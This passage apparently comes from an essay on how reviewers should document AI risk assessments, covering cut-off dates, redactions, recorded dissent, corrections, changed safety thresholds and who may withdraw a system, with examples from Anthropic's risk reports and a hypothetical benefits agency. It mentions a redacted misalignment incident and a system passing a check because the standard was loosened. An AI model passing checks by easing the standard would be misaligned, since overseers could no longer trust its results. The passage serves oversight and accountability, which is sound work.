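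The cut-off date shows readers which events the reviewers could not have considered, but reviewers should not use it as a reason to leave out bad news. Anthropic's August report describes a training error that the company discovered after the report's cut-off date.

The reviewers should list under gaps anything they removed from the published version and state whether it affected their conclusions. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic showed the redacted text to an internal review team and to METR and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

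Recording dissent is uncomfortable but informative. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, the model produced a review that noted its conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that the company had completely redacted an important incident, and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the misalignment rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model's verdict on its own developer's safety report isn't independent evidence, but having it search for omissions takes little time, and people can check what it finds. At the benefits agency, a specialist who disagrees should be able to record their reasons anonymously.

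A correction should include the old result beside the new one, a description of how the error was found, and a list of the decisions that relied on the old result. For example, if the agency's earlier coverage figure was wrong, someone also has to check the appeals office's answers from that quarter.

The reviewers should also record any change to the criteria, because a system can pass by meeting an easier standard. Between its two reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old version applied to AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and the new one applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic concedes that its models may give relevant attackers significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the danger that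 concerns it, which may be true. When a threshold changes, reviewers should give the result under both versions at least once, so that readers can tell whether the system passed because it became safer or because the standard became easier.

Finally, the record should name the people who may restrict or withdraw the system, and a deputy for each. Under Anthropic's policy, the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but employees also need to know whom to call. At the benefits agency, the head of benefits policy should be able to withdraw a topic without the consent of the team that runs the assistant. Restoring the topic should require evidence that the repair worked and the signature of someone outside that team.
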